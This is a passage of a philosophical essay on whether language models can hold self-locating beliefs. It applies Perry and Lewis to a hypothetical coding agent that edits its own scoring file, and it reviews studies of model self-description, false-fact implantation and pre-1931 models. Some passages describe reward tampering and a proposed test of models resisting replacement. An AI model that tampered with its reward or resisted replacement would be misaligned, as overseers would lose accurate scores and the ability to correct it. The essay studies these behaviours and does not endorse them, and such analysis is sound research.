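Many philosophers accept this lesson, but Cappelen and Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), think it rests on a mistake. They retell the supermarket story so that the shopper's beliefs about himself don't change. In their version, quoted in Ninan's *De Se Attitudes and Action* (2019), a shopper is looking for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps walking past Superman. When the shopper realises that Superman is Clark Kent, he tells Superman to clean up. His belief that Clark Kent was making a mess doesn't explain this action without his realisation that Clark Kent is Superman.

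Explanations of action often stop working when one name for a thing replaces another, whether or not either name is "I". Philosophers call this opacity, and they call the resulting problems Frege puzzles, after Gottlob Frege. According to a review of *The Inessential Indexical* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cappelen and Dever treat the case of the two gods as one more Frege puzzle. If they are right, a model that fails to locate itself lacks only the ordinary information that two descriptions fit the same thing. It might then learn who it is from text, the way it learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens.

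Ninan agrees that the sugar story doesn't show that beliefs about oneself are special, but he thinks another of Perry's examples does. Al and Betty are hiking when a bear starts to chase Al. Both want the bear to leave, and both believe that it will leave if Al rolls up in a ball. Al rolls up and Betty doesn't. Neither is confused about who anyone is, so there is no identity left for Betty to learn.

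Ninan then compares two ways beliefs can match. They can be true in exactly the same circumstances, and they can motivate the same actions when combined with the same desires. Al's belief "if I roll up, the bear will leave" is true in the same circumstances as Betty's belief about Al. But however Betty thought of Al, no belief of hers that is true in just those circumstances would normally lead her to roll up.

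Ordinary beliefs seem to be different. If Carl wants to visit Mark Twain's grave and believes that Twain is buried in Elmira, he has a reason to go to Elmira. A sceptic could point out that Diane might want the same thing and believe that Samuel Clemens is buried in Elmira, but go to Poughkeepsie because she thinks Twain is buried there. Ninan answers that Diane can also have a belief that matches Carl's in both ways, by believing that Mark Twain is buried in Elmira, whereas Betty has no equivalent option. Ninan hasn't proved the general claim, which he offers as a plausible hypothesis, but it identifies a difference that the Superman story misses.

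Cappelen and Dever have another argument, which matters more for machines. They propose that an agent has an inventory of actions it can perform, and that an intention leads to action when its content matches something in the inventory. On this view, someone using a fax machine has to represent the buttons and their positions but need not represent themselves. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this account works badly for deliberate choices. When Margo decides to play tennis, she seems to intend her own playing, and it would be odd for her to intend to perform someone else's action.

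Perry's later work accepts part of the point about action. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) says that readers wrongly took him to be claiming that people need a sort of mental "I" to act. A person who sees a full mug of beer arrive on the table learns that there is beer in front of them, without any inner word for themselves. When they reach for the mug, the beer goes to their own lips because of how arms work. Perry calls this design efficient, because different people can make the same movement and each get their own drink.

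A software agent can tamper with its own reward without representing the reward as its own. Suppose a thousand copies of a coding agent, each on a separate machine, issue the same command to edit the scoring file in the current folder. Each copy changes the score for its own attempt, and none has to work out which copy it is. By the same reasoning, a model that never uses the word "I" might still be responding to facts about its own position.

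### From knowing about AIs to finding one's own score

A model could get from general knowledge to a belief about its own reward in three steps. The first is to learn that trained AIs exist. A corpus with enough machine-learning papers can teach a model that developers train language models by reinforcement learning, that programs often do the grading, and that some models have edited those programs. This knowledge is like the campers' guidebook, and a model could learn it perfectly while still continuing text as a human author.

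The next step is self-classification, in which the model treats itself as one of these AIs. In Lewis's terms, it ascribes to itself a property that only some inhabitants of the world have. This is already a belief *de se*, since no description of AIs implies that the reader is one. But many systems share the property, so the model is like Lingens if he knew only that he was someone lost in a library.

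Situational identification narrows this down to a particular system, run and scoring process. It can come in degrees. A model might correctly identify the company that trained it but not whether its current task is a test, or identify the exact program grading it but get its own name wrong.

The self-location account of the coding agent requires situational identification, though only a small part of it. Suppose the machine holds two scoring files, one for this agent's attempt and one for another agent's attempt at the same task. An agent that knows about graders and takes itself to be an AI might have a reason to look for a scoring file, but it wouldn't know from that alone which of the two to edit. To raise its own score on purpose, it has to connect one file with the current attempt, perhaps by finding the name of its working folder in the file. It doesn't have to know its developer, its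 version or the date. It may not even have to classify itself as an AI, because a model that took itself to be a human contractor could still find the scoring file for its own work.

The original example has only one scoring file, and the agent can access it. An agent that merely wanted the scoring program to return the highest mark would edit that file and raise its own reward by doing so. The edit therefore doesn't prove that the agent identified anything as its own. It requires situational identification only if the agent edited the file because the file computes its own score, as the self-location account claims.

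### What a model's "I" could refer to

Perry had one body and one cart, so once he realised his mistake, there was no doubt about who "I" was. For a language model, "I" could refer to the weights (the parameters that training adjusts), which may produce thousands of conversations at once, to the running instance handling one conversation or task, or to the assistant character, which appears in many conversations and might survive a change of weights. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's identity could coherently have any of several boundaries, including the instance, the model and the persona, and reports that models generally prefer the coherent options.

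The philosopher David Chalmers defends a version of the running instance in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the four options Chalmers considers: the model, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of it, and a "thread". A thread is needed because a data centre can pass one conversation between several machines, each of which receives the conversation so far. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* compares this to an online shopping cart, which may also run on several machines but is still a single cart that a customer can use.

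Chalmers asks what users talk to, and the answer doesn't necessarily settle what a model's own "I" refers to. But the options have different consequences for an agent that tampers with its reward. The score is for one attempt by a single thread. The training procedure then uses the score to change the weights, normally after the thread has finished. The change may also affect how the assistant character behaves in later conversations.

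An agent that identified with its thread would have little to gain from influencing training, since it would not be there afterwards. It might still edit the scoring file if it wanted a high score for its own sake. An agent that identified with the weights could edit the file to affect how training changes it. One that identified with the character might care only whether later models had its values, even if they ran on new weights. When people say a model "protects itself", they are usually assuming one of these identities.

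Self-classification doesn't require the model to decide whether "I" refers to the weights, the thread or the character, because "I am an AI" is reasonable to say of any of them. Situational identification requires more, because an agent looking for its own scoring file has to pick out at least the present attempt. Understanding itself as a character with a name and a personality isn't enough for that.

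### Where a small model's "I" came from

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tested versions of models saved at different points in training to trace how they come to describe themselves as AIs. She used Pythia and OLMo 2, two model families whose developers have published these versions. Pythia learned from the Pile, a corpus compiled before transcripts of AI assistants were common. OLMo 2 learned from newer text that includes such transcripts, and its developers also released a version from each stage of post-training.

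Most base models can't usefully answer questions, so Šekrst had them continue short pieces of text. She took ten statements, such as "I am conscious" and "I am afraid of being shut down", and built five prompts around each. The first was a bare question followed by "A:". The second began a story in which somebody asks a chatbot the question, and stopped where the chatbot starts to speak. The third quoted the statement and asked what had generated it, and the fourth described a model being asked the question. The fifth described the reader as a system with no inner life and then gave the question. She collected 25 continuations per prompt, or 1,250 for each saved version of a model.

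A Pythia model with 410 million parameters almost never described itself as an AI. Only 62 of 42,500 continuations from 34 saved versions, about 0.15 per cent, contained a first-person statement of being one. Šekrst read all 62 and found them accidental. The model usually continued as a human, such as someone discussing meditation or answering a reporter. This is a sensible prediction, since nearly everyone in the Pile who answers such a question is human, but it means the model didn't treat "you" as referring to itself.

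The OLMo 2 base model, with about a billion parameters, produced 765 first-person statements of being an AI in 40,000 continuations, and 74 per cent of them came after the story prompt. With the bare question, the rate was only 0.8 per cent. The model mentioned AIs in the third person far more often, in 29 per cent of all continuations. The first-person statements had appeared by 147 billion tokens of pretraining and became no more common over the remaining 3.8 trillion or so.

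The 74 per cent figure is partly due to the test itself, because the story prompt stops just as a chatbot is about to speak. A model that writes "I am a computer program" at that point is continuing the scene correctly. Still, the low rate elsewhere supports Šekrst's interpretation that the base model had learned to write about machines that describe themselves but had not learned to describe itself.

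After post-training, the pattern reversed. The base model's continuations contained about 6 or 7 first-person statements of being an AI for every 100 third-person mentions of AIs, while the finished assistant's contained 195. Šekrst describes this as a change from writing about the depicted AI to writing as it, and adds that a novelist who switches from "she" to "I" has not become the character.

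To find out where the new self-description came from, Šekrst counted phrases in the training text. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens. The last two columns cover OLMo 2's post-training data, which consisted of example dialogues followed by pairs of better and worse answers.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma (newer web text) | Example dialogues | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
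| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

"As an AI language model" is nearly ten thousand times as frequent in the example dialogues as in Dolma, and it never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. Šekrst had expected the base model to learn the usual denials from the assistant transcripts in OLMo 2's pretraining text, but it didn't. She gave the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared six possible endings. The base model assigned "feelings" about 0.1 per cent of the probability and "access" far more. After training on the example dialogues, the model assigned "feelings" about 25 per cent.

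Those dialogues came to about 0.65 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. Dolma is only a stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, and the preference data include rejected answers, but neither problem could account for differences this large. These differences complicate the argument that self-location and trope imitation come from the same text, because the habit of saying "I am an AI" came mostly from a small set of dialogues that people had chosen for the purpose.

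### What happens without the chat template

Much of the reversal comes from formatting. Developers train assistants on text with a chat template, hidden markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Šekrst tested the base model on plain text and the finished assistant with its chat template, so the thirtyfold change combines the effects of training and format. She then also tested the finished assistant on plain text.

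| Measure | Base model, plain text | Finished assistant, plain text | Finished assistant, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations that state in the first person that the speaker is an AI | 1.8% | 5.2% | 33.8% |
| First-person statements per 100 third-person mentions of AIs | 6 | 17 | 195 |
| Affirmative answers to the bare questions | 30.0% | 32.4% | 8.0% |
| Denials after the prompt says the system has no inner life | 53.6% | 48.8% | 92.0% |

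Without the template, the finished assistant still described itself as an AI about three times as often as the base model did. But most of the increase disappeared, and its answers about inner life returned to roughly where they had been before post-training. Šekrst concludes that post-training gave the model a disposition that belongs to the assistant character, and that the template activates it. She also points out that plain text is unfamiliar to a model trained on chats, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

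The study was meant to determine when a model's statements about itself count as evidence for what they say. Under Šekrst's reference condition, which draws on Perry and Lewis, such a statement is about the model that made it only when the "I" in the statement refers to that model. A separate causation condition requires the reported state to help produce the report. She judges that the base models fail the reference condition because their "I" refers to whichever speaker the text suggests.

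Šekrst makes a weaker claim about the finished assistant, that its description of itself changes with the prompt. When she asked whether it was conscious, it said no 23 times out of 25, but when she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times out of 25. When she asked for a diary entry "as yourself", it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning. It was capable of writing recognisably AI content, and did so in 12 of 25 entries when she asked it to write as a fictional AI.

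The changing answers about consciousness are weak evidence about whether "I" refers. A person who changes their mind about whether they have free will is talking about the same person both times, and Šekrst accepts that instability alone doesn't show that "I" has failed to refer. The diaries are stronger evidence, since a model that had firmly classified itself as an AI would have less reason to write about jogging in a park. Even so, the model might have treated the request as creative writing.

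None of the models had more than 1.4 billion parameters, and Šekrst says we can't tell from her data how assistants with many more parameters behave. Eight of the ten statements in the main test concern experience, understanding or preferences. The other two are plainer and concern whether the model remembers earlier conversations and whether it is made of parameters. No statement concerns which system the model is, who trained it or how it is scored. The study is therefore informative about self-classification in small models, but not about situational identification. It also measures only what the models say, and Perry's example of the beer drinker shows that a creature can act on its own position without having a word for itself.

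### What it is, or whose part to speak

OLMo 2 outputs "I am an AI" when the format indicates that the assistant is speaking, and mostly stops when the format is removed. This could suggest that post-training taught it only which character's lines to produce. Šekrst compares this with an actress in *Hamlet* who says she is Danish in the third act and denies it at home. Her denial is an answer and her claim on stage is a line, because she has a life offstage. Šekrst thinks that language models have no equivalent of that life, because everything they produce comes from the same process of predicting text.

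The effect of the template is equally consistent with the model having located itself. A model that had done so should also stop speaking for itself when completing somebody else's document, and "Q: Are you conscious? A:" in plain text looks like part of a document. The template may be the model's best evidence that the next words will be its own. Lingens, too, would lose track of where he was if he could no longer see the shelves. The template experiment does establish that the self-description depends on a cue, but people's locating beliefs also depend on cues.

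The answer also depends on what "I" refers to. If it refers to the assistant character, then learning to speak that part by default is much the same as learning what "I" refers to, and Šekrst's contrast between the part and the self largely disappears. If it refers to the weights or the thread, the model would also have to connect what the character says about itself with the machine producing the words. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude models answered differently about "Claude" and about "you", which suggests that the character and the addressee can differ even in much larger models.

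The best-supported conclusion is that post-training taught OLMo 2 a limited form of self-classification, which operates mainly in the assistant's turn. A coding agent that edits a file because the file computes the agent's score needs more than this. The people who write example dialogues can tell a model in advance that it is an AI, that it is called OLMo and that developers grade its work, but not which file will grade a future attempt. The agent has to find that out from the machine it is working on.

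## The argument that both come from the same text

Self-location might be only a special case of trope imitation, because a model learns the facts about AI from the same text as the stories. In numbered steps, this common-source argument runs as follows:

1. What a text-trained model knows about AI comes from text.
2. That text mixes technical accounts with stories, and training treats both alike.
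3. Beliefs with the same source, learned in the same way, do not differ in kind.
4. Self-location is therefore trope imitation that happens to be true.

Suppose the coding agent that edits its scoring file has learned from papers that a program often computes a model's reward, and from novels that machines seize whatever controls them. Training on both kinds of text adjusted the same parameters, and both make the edit more likely. Someone who accepts the argument sees no reason to call one influence self-knowledge and the other imitation, even though the papers happened to be right about systems like this agent and the novels were mostly wrong.

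The conclusion depends on a very broad sense of "imitation". By the same reasoning, an electrician who follows a manual's instruction to cut the power before opening a socket is imitating the manual. That result is odd, but it doesn't refute the argument, and each premise is somewhat plausible.

### Whether training treats fact and fiction alike

Pretraining treats fiction and nonfiction alike in one sense, because it scores a model's guess at the next word of a novel or a physics paper by the same rule, regardless of truth. But that rule can still teach a model to treat them differently. To predict text well, a model has to tell genres apart, since "The computer refused to" continues differently in a space opera than in a repair manual. The argument depends on whether a model also relies more on trustworthy text when it answers questions or acts.

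*TruthfulQA* (2021), an early test, collects questions likely to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers that copy what people have written. One question in its fiction category asks what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, and OpenAI's GPT-3 answered it falsely. The best-known rules of this kind are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from short stories. If GPT-3 drew on these laws, it used fiction to answer a factual question about systems like itself, as the common-source argument would predict. Still, this is one answer from a model released in 2020, when there was much less text about real AI systems to learn from.

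In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether a model can learn to rely on one source more than another. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions about famous people, with a random string in place of each name. For example, a question might ask what "xyz" did, with the answer "Queen". Separate documents defined these aliases, for example by stating that xyz is Cleopatra. Every definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, while those with the unreliable tag never did.

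The model then trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which definitions were right. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Its earlier training with the tags had changed how much it learned from later text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned something about how to learn although nobody had designed the training for that purpose.

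The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so by the measure that training uses, it had learned them equally. But it used one kind more when answering questions. Texts that the training rule treats equally can therefore differ in how much they influence what the model later says.

The model also seems to have done this without keeping a record of its sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity while it answered questions about an alias, and tried to predict from it which tag had introduced that alias. In their standard set-up, they did no better than chance. This makes it unlikely that the model checks a claim's source before using it. They suggest that the tag has its effect during training. After the model has been trained on the reliable tag, an adjustment that helps it predict a definition with that tag also tends to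 improve its answers about the alias. If real models work similarly, one could give research papers more weight than novels and still be unable to identify which of its beliefs came from which.

The effect was small, though consistent over twenty repetitions, and the data were artificial. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, which fits poorly with the idea that it had learned to trust the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this result, and it went away when they ran both stages of training together.

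The tags were meaningless strings whose reliability the model had to discover. A corpus also contains plain statements that something is false or made up, and models seem to be surprisingly bad at learning from those. In a smaller experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the tags with "is" and "is not". When asked who an alias stood for, the model relied more on the "is" statements than on the "is not" statements. But when asked about the person's attributes, such as the country they had lived in, it did not favor the "is" statements. The words "is not" apparently didn't stop the model from associating the alias with the person.

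Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found something similar with much more realistic text. They tested how deeply a model believes a false claim after training on documents that assert it. For each of 24 claims, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One set of documents presented 450°F as the usual temperature for baking cakes (the real figure is about 350°F). The models generally applied the false claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually maintained them even when told that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles.

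Slocum and colleagues also tried labelling the documents as false. The models could recognise the label when asked about it, but it weakened belief only in egregious claims (those that contradict basic science or history). Belief in these claims was fragile even without a label. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

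So these models did filter their training documents to some extent, but whether a claim fit their other knowledge mattered more than any warning on the document. Such filtering could correct many of the things fiction teaches about AI. A model trained on thousands of technical papers has plenty of evidence against the idea that every AI obeys Asimov's laws. The wireheading trope, in which an AI seizes its own reward, is harder to filter out this way because essays on AI safety argue at length that an AI would do this, and researchers have seen systems do it.

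Developers can also train a model to accept claims from a particular place in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested this by putting false statements inside a special tag and measuring how strongly the model's internal activity marked them as false. Before training, the model marked them as false and stuck to them in only 0.6 per cent of conversations in which someone argued back. After training, the measure fell almost to zero for false statements inside the tag, and the models stuck to them in 47 to 55 per cent of conversations. The measure also fell for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the models had become more credulous in general as well as more trusting of the tag.

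The premise therefore holds for the training rule but not, in general, for what a model learns. None of these experiments compared novels about AI with papers about AI, as the argument requires. The nearest evidence is Tice and colleagues' finding that documents that directly described AIs' choices changed models' answers much more than stories did, but that difference could have come from how closely the documents resembled the test.

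### What people know only because someone told them

Nobody remembers being born, so people know their date of birth from their parents or a birth certificate. Very few people have seen their own brain, so they know they have one because teachers and books say that humans do. Philosophers call this kind of source testimony. If learning something from other people's words made it mere imitation, much of what people know about themselves would be imitation too.

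Children also get facts and stories from the same people. A parent may tell a child that her birthday is in May and that a fairy collects teeth from under pillows. The child believes both because her parent said so, but only her belief about her birthday is knowledge. Beliefs learned in the same way from the same source can evidently differ in whether they are knowledge.

A defender of the argument could accept this and say that the two beliefs are the same kind of mental state, and that one just happens to be true. But truth isn't the only difference between them. Officials who register refugees without papers often enter 1 January as the date of birth. Suppose two people read "1 January" on their identity cards. One card copies a hospital record, and an official filled in the other by default, but by luck its owner really was born on 1 January. Both people form a true belief by reading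 a card. Only the person with the hospital record knows their birthday, because the other card would have carried the same date whenever its owner had been born.

The owner of the default card has a belief that was copied from a text and happens to be true, which is what the common-source argument attributes to models. A model could easily have such a belief. For example, it might describe itself as running in a large data centre because AIs in stories do, and be right. But the card example also shows that not every belief learned from a card is like this, so a defender of the argument would have to show that a model's beliefs about itself resemble the default date more than the recorded one.

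The defender might reply that the cards had different sources, a hospital in one case and an official's habit in the other. This is reasonable, but it undermines the argument's other premise, that trope imitation and self-location come from the same source. If texts written for different reasons count as different sources, then a paper on reinforcement learning and a novel about a murderous computer are different sources, even in the same corpus. Counting the whole corpus as one source avoids that problem, but then the two identity cards can count as one source too, and beliefs from a single source clearly can differ. There seems to be no way of counting sources that makes both premises true.

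### When an origin does count against a belief

Judging a belief only by where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves, so its origin in a daydream is no reason to doubt it. The common-source argument involves a closely related mistake, which is to classify a model's belief about itself by its origin alone, without considering what the belief responds to or what the model can do with it. The argument does not imply that the belief is false.

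Origins do matter in some cases, as Šekrst explains with an example about rain. If somebody says that it is raining, a listener learns about the weather because the weather was part of the reason the person spoke. A recording of the same sentence provides no information about today's weather. A listener who finds out that they heard a recording loses their reason to think it is raining, but doesn't learn that it is dry. An origin undermines a belief in this way when it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true.

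Šekrst applies this to models' statements about consciousness. The people who choose between answers in preference training have no access to any inner state the model might have. If a model did have experiences, nothing in this process would detect that its trained denials were false, and the model would go on making them just as often. The same objection applies to trained claims of being conscious, so Šekrst concludes that neither kind of statement is good evidence.

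However, her reasoning doesn't extend to everything a model has learned to say about itself. The people who wrote "as an AI language model" into example dialogues couldn't check whether the model had feelings, but they knew they were writing for a language model. They would not have written the same words for a human trainee. So a model that repeats them has learned something from people who knew it, as a child does when she learns her birthday. The statements "I am an AI" and "I have no feelings" often appear in the same sentence of training text, but the writers had much better grounds for the first.

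Šekrst points out that human talk about feelings is also learned, and that it counts as evidence because there are independent reasons to think it depends on what people feel. She also grants that tracing a model's words completely to its training data doesn't prove that nothing else contributes to them. So for both people and models, finding out that a self-description was learned doesn't settle whether it is good evidence.

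### The step that no description supplies

A biology textbook can state that humans have brains, but each reader has to supply the fact that they are human, which they do so easily that they don't notice. For a model, the equivalent step is classifying itself. The common-source argument leaves this step out when it moves from premises about what a model knows about AI to a conclusion about what the model takes itself to be.

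Text can contain the words "you are an AI", but they inform readers about themselves only if those readers take the words as addressed to them. A child whose parent tells her "You were born on 3 May" learns her birthday because she understands that the parent is talking to her. Someone who finds the same sentence in a letter in a bottle learns nothing about their own birthday. Similarly, a model could treat "you are an AI" as a line in a play and continue the play.

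One reply is that this step also comes from text, because developers write the example dialogues from which a model acquires the first person. Text does cause the step, but a person could understand all of those dialogues, missing no fact about AIs in them, and still have no tendency to call themselves an AI. The dialogues change how a model uses information it may already have, by making it answer as the system being described. A text can cause this change without stating anything equivalent to it.

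This weakens the common-source argument, but it doesn't show that self-location has something all trope imitation lacks. A model that acts on an expectation about AIs has already classed itself as an AI, so this kind of imitation can't explain self-location away.

### Models that have read only old books

Researchers can test the claim that models get their knowledge of AI from text by removing that text and seeing what knowledge remains. When Tice and colleagues filtered AI out of their corpus, they removed the tropes and the technical facts together. A corpus that ends early enough is more useful because it keeps the tropes without the technical facts. People were telling stories about rebellious artificial beings long before anyone built a computer. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers called robots wipe out the human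 race, appeared in English in 1923. No author of that time described a program that learns to predict text, let alone one whose answers another program scores.

The largest model of this kind is Talkie. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe how they trained it, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used an earlier limit for TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus runs from 1700 to 1913 and contains 54 billion tokens, nearly 98 per cent of them from digitised books in Harvard's library. It can include *Frankenstein* but not *R.U.R.*

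Talkie has told users that it is human. When asked to describe itself in human terms, it described a man of Scottish and English descent, born in Virginia in 1856, who had studied law but never practised. That request more or less invited a human answer. Claude asked a fairer question, whether Talkie was a human being or a machine or automaton. Talkie called itself a living being with a body, able to love, hate and tell right from wrong. The word "automaton" was common in 1930 and the question offered it as an option, so Talkie had a word for what it is. But these are single replies that people happened to post online, and they shouldn't be treated as a measurement. Luo and colleagues' main tests of TypewriterLM cover historical events and general ability, so they reveal little about what that model takes itself to be.

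Talkie doesn't appear able to identify its own place in time, either. Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes David Duvenaud as saying that Talkie has no system prompt (standing instructions that might have told it about itself) and that such models are "not smart enough yet" to work out their cut-off date by introspection. In principle, a model could infer from having a lot of information about the 1920s and none about the 1940s that its training text stopped somewhere in between. Talkie's replies instead assume different dates. In one it wrote about the year 1950 as though it were living in 1846, and in another it estimated the population of London in 1926.

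This may be partly a general weakness with dates. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found Talkie only modestly good at writing in the style of a given decade. It also notes that training on old text doesn't guarantee that a model will understand how periods within that text differ. A model that has trouble telling 1840s text from 1920s text would also have trouble placing itself in either decade.

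Talkie gives weaker support than it first appears to for the claim that models learn about AI from text. It is a language model trained without text about language models, and it shows no sign of having discovered that it is one. But the small Pythia model that Šekrst tested was trained on modern text, including text about AI, and it too almost always continued as a human. It lacked post-training on dialogues in which an AI speaks. Talkie also lacks this, because Levine and colleagues avoided modern chat transcripts to keep out modern expectations of what a chat assistant should be like.

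Their replacement may even have taught Talkie to answer as a person. They built its early post-training from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works, and the "I" in a Victorian model letter is a human being. TypewriterLM has a purer form of the same problem, because some of its example dialogues use the words of speakers in British parliamentary debates held between 1853 and 1864. A model that learns to converse from Members of Parliament learns to say "I" as a human would, and would probably keep doing so whatever else was in its corpus.

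A comparison between two models could separate these explanations. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, and they offer it for controlled comparisons on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page. If someone gave this base model Talkie's period post-training, the two models would differ mainly in their pretraining text. Both could then be asked what they were. If the twin answered that it was a machine and Talkie answered that it was a Virginian, the modern accounts of AI would explain the difference. If both answered that they were human, the post-training dialogues would matter more than anything about machines in the pretraining text.

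Even that comparison would be imperfect. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), who used Talkie to study how people today think about the past, warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cut-off date. The software that transcribes old text from scanned pages makes many mistakes. In Levine and colleagues' tests, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. People in the past also wrote about different subjects.

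Talkie's limited ability is a more serious problem. Yakura and colleagues note that it is worse than current models at staying coherent in long conversations. Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about events from before their cut-off dates, and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some further information. Talkie answered correctly for 34.5 per cent of events, and the better version of TypewriterLM for 6.2 per cent. A model that can't reliably recall well-known events from its own corpus might fail to identify what it is for the same reasons, and a much larger model trained on the same books might do better. Duvenaud's use of "yet" is consistent with that possibility.

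Modern information has also leaked into both models. An earlier, smaller Talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the present version has some about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM gave answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these answers to journals that began before 1913 and continued after it. Their filter had dated each journal by its first volume. The leaks they measured were small, and Talkie's output reflected knowledge of at most 0.9 per cent of later events.

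Modern models also influenced Talkie's post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers, and its final round of training used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues say this inevitably shaped its behaviour, and report that an earlier version answered in lists after reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, allowing its training answers to contain only words from the historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They still used modern models to help write and select the instructions.

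The leaks and the help from Claude probably matter less than Talkie's size for the question of self-description. Both ought to push a model towards calling itself a machine, since modern text contains more about thinking machines and Claude is one, but Talkie claimed to be human. They would matter much more if it had called itself an AI, because nobody could tell whether it had worked this out or picked it up from its judge.

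Historical models might eventually help researchers study the tropes too. A researcher could tell a model like Talkie that its employer is about to replace it, addressing it as an automaton in half the runs and as a clerk in the other half. If it resisted mainly as an automaton, old stories about artificial beings would be a likely cause, since it has no technical account of AI to reason from. Resistance in both roles would point to a broader source, such as the many servants and slaves in old books who defy their masters. Researchers can't yet use these models to study reward tampering itself. Given sample programs to learn from, the models have produced only one-line programs and small changes to the samples, including their best-known success, which changed a plus sign to a minus.

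The claim that models get their knowledge of AI from text still stands, mostly because nothing has yet counted against it, though a working agent can also learn about its own case from the machine it runs on. But the claim can't support the conclusion without the other premises. A model trained on one corpus can rely on some passages more than others, and two people can read the same date on a card when only one of them knows it is their birthday.

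## Whether accuracy draws the line

According to the common-source argument, self-location is trope imitation that happens to be true. Someone could accept this and reply that truth is what distinguishes self-location from mere imitation. On this proposal, a model locates itself when it describes itself accurately and in detail, and imitates a trope when it repeats things that are false of it. For example, a model locates itself if it correctly says that it is a neural network that learned to predict text and that a test program scores its code, but it imitates HAL if it complains about its lonely years aboard a spaceship.

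Detail matters because a vague description can easily be true by accident. A model could learn to say "I am a machine" from almost any robot in fiction. But if a description contains ten separate details, and a guess would get each one right half the time, guessing would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. A long and correct description therefore needs another explanation, and the obvious one is that the model has information about itself. The proposal is also easy to apply, because developers know who trained a model and how they score it, so they can check its answers without examining its internal activity.

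### A true story and a wrong name

A hypothetical novel from 2010 describes a machine that learns by predicting the next word of every book in print. Its makers hire people to choose between its answers, then give it programming problems graded by a script called judge.py. The novelist knew nothing about AI research and made all of this up. Years later, a developer happens to train a model in exactly this way, with the novel in the training data. When users ask the model about its training, it repeats the machine's speech from the novel, and every detail is true of the model.

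The proposal counts this as self-location, although the model is like the refugee whose default date of birth happened to be right. The calculation about ten details doesn't help, because it assumes the model guesses each detail separately. Here the unlikely coincidence was that the novelist's details matched the developer's choices, and the model only had to copy the novelist.

A more realistic case is harder to classify. Some people who write scenarios about AI follow the research closely, and one of them might correctly predict how a company will train its next model. A model that repeated the scenario would be accurate because of the forecaster's good judgement, not luck, but it would still be repeating a forecast about a system that didn't yet exist. Its answers would be as accurate as if it had learned them from the company's documentation, so we couldn't tell from their accuracy whether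 they came from a novel that was right by luck, an informed forecast or the documentation.

The opposite problem arises when a model is wrong about most things but right about the one that matters. Suppose a coding agent believes it is Claude, made by Anthropic, when another company built it. It probably also has false beliefs about its size and training data. But it recognises its own scoring file by the folder name the file contains, and edits the file to raise its reward. The proposal classes this agent as an imitator because most of its self-description is false, even though it picked out the right file. Similarly, Perry could have been wrong about his own name and still straightened the right sack.

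A defender could reply by judging each belief separately. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) divides models' mistakes about themselves into six kinds, including giving the wrong name, the wrong abilities and the wrong creator. Judged this way, the agent would have located itself with respect to the scoring file but not with respect to its maker. This is an improvement, but it doesn't resolve the case of the novel, where every belief is true.

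### Models that name the wrong maker

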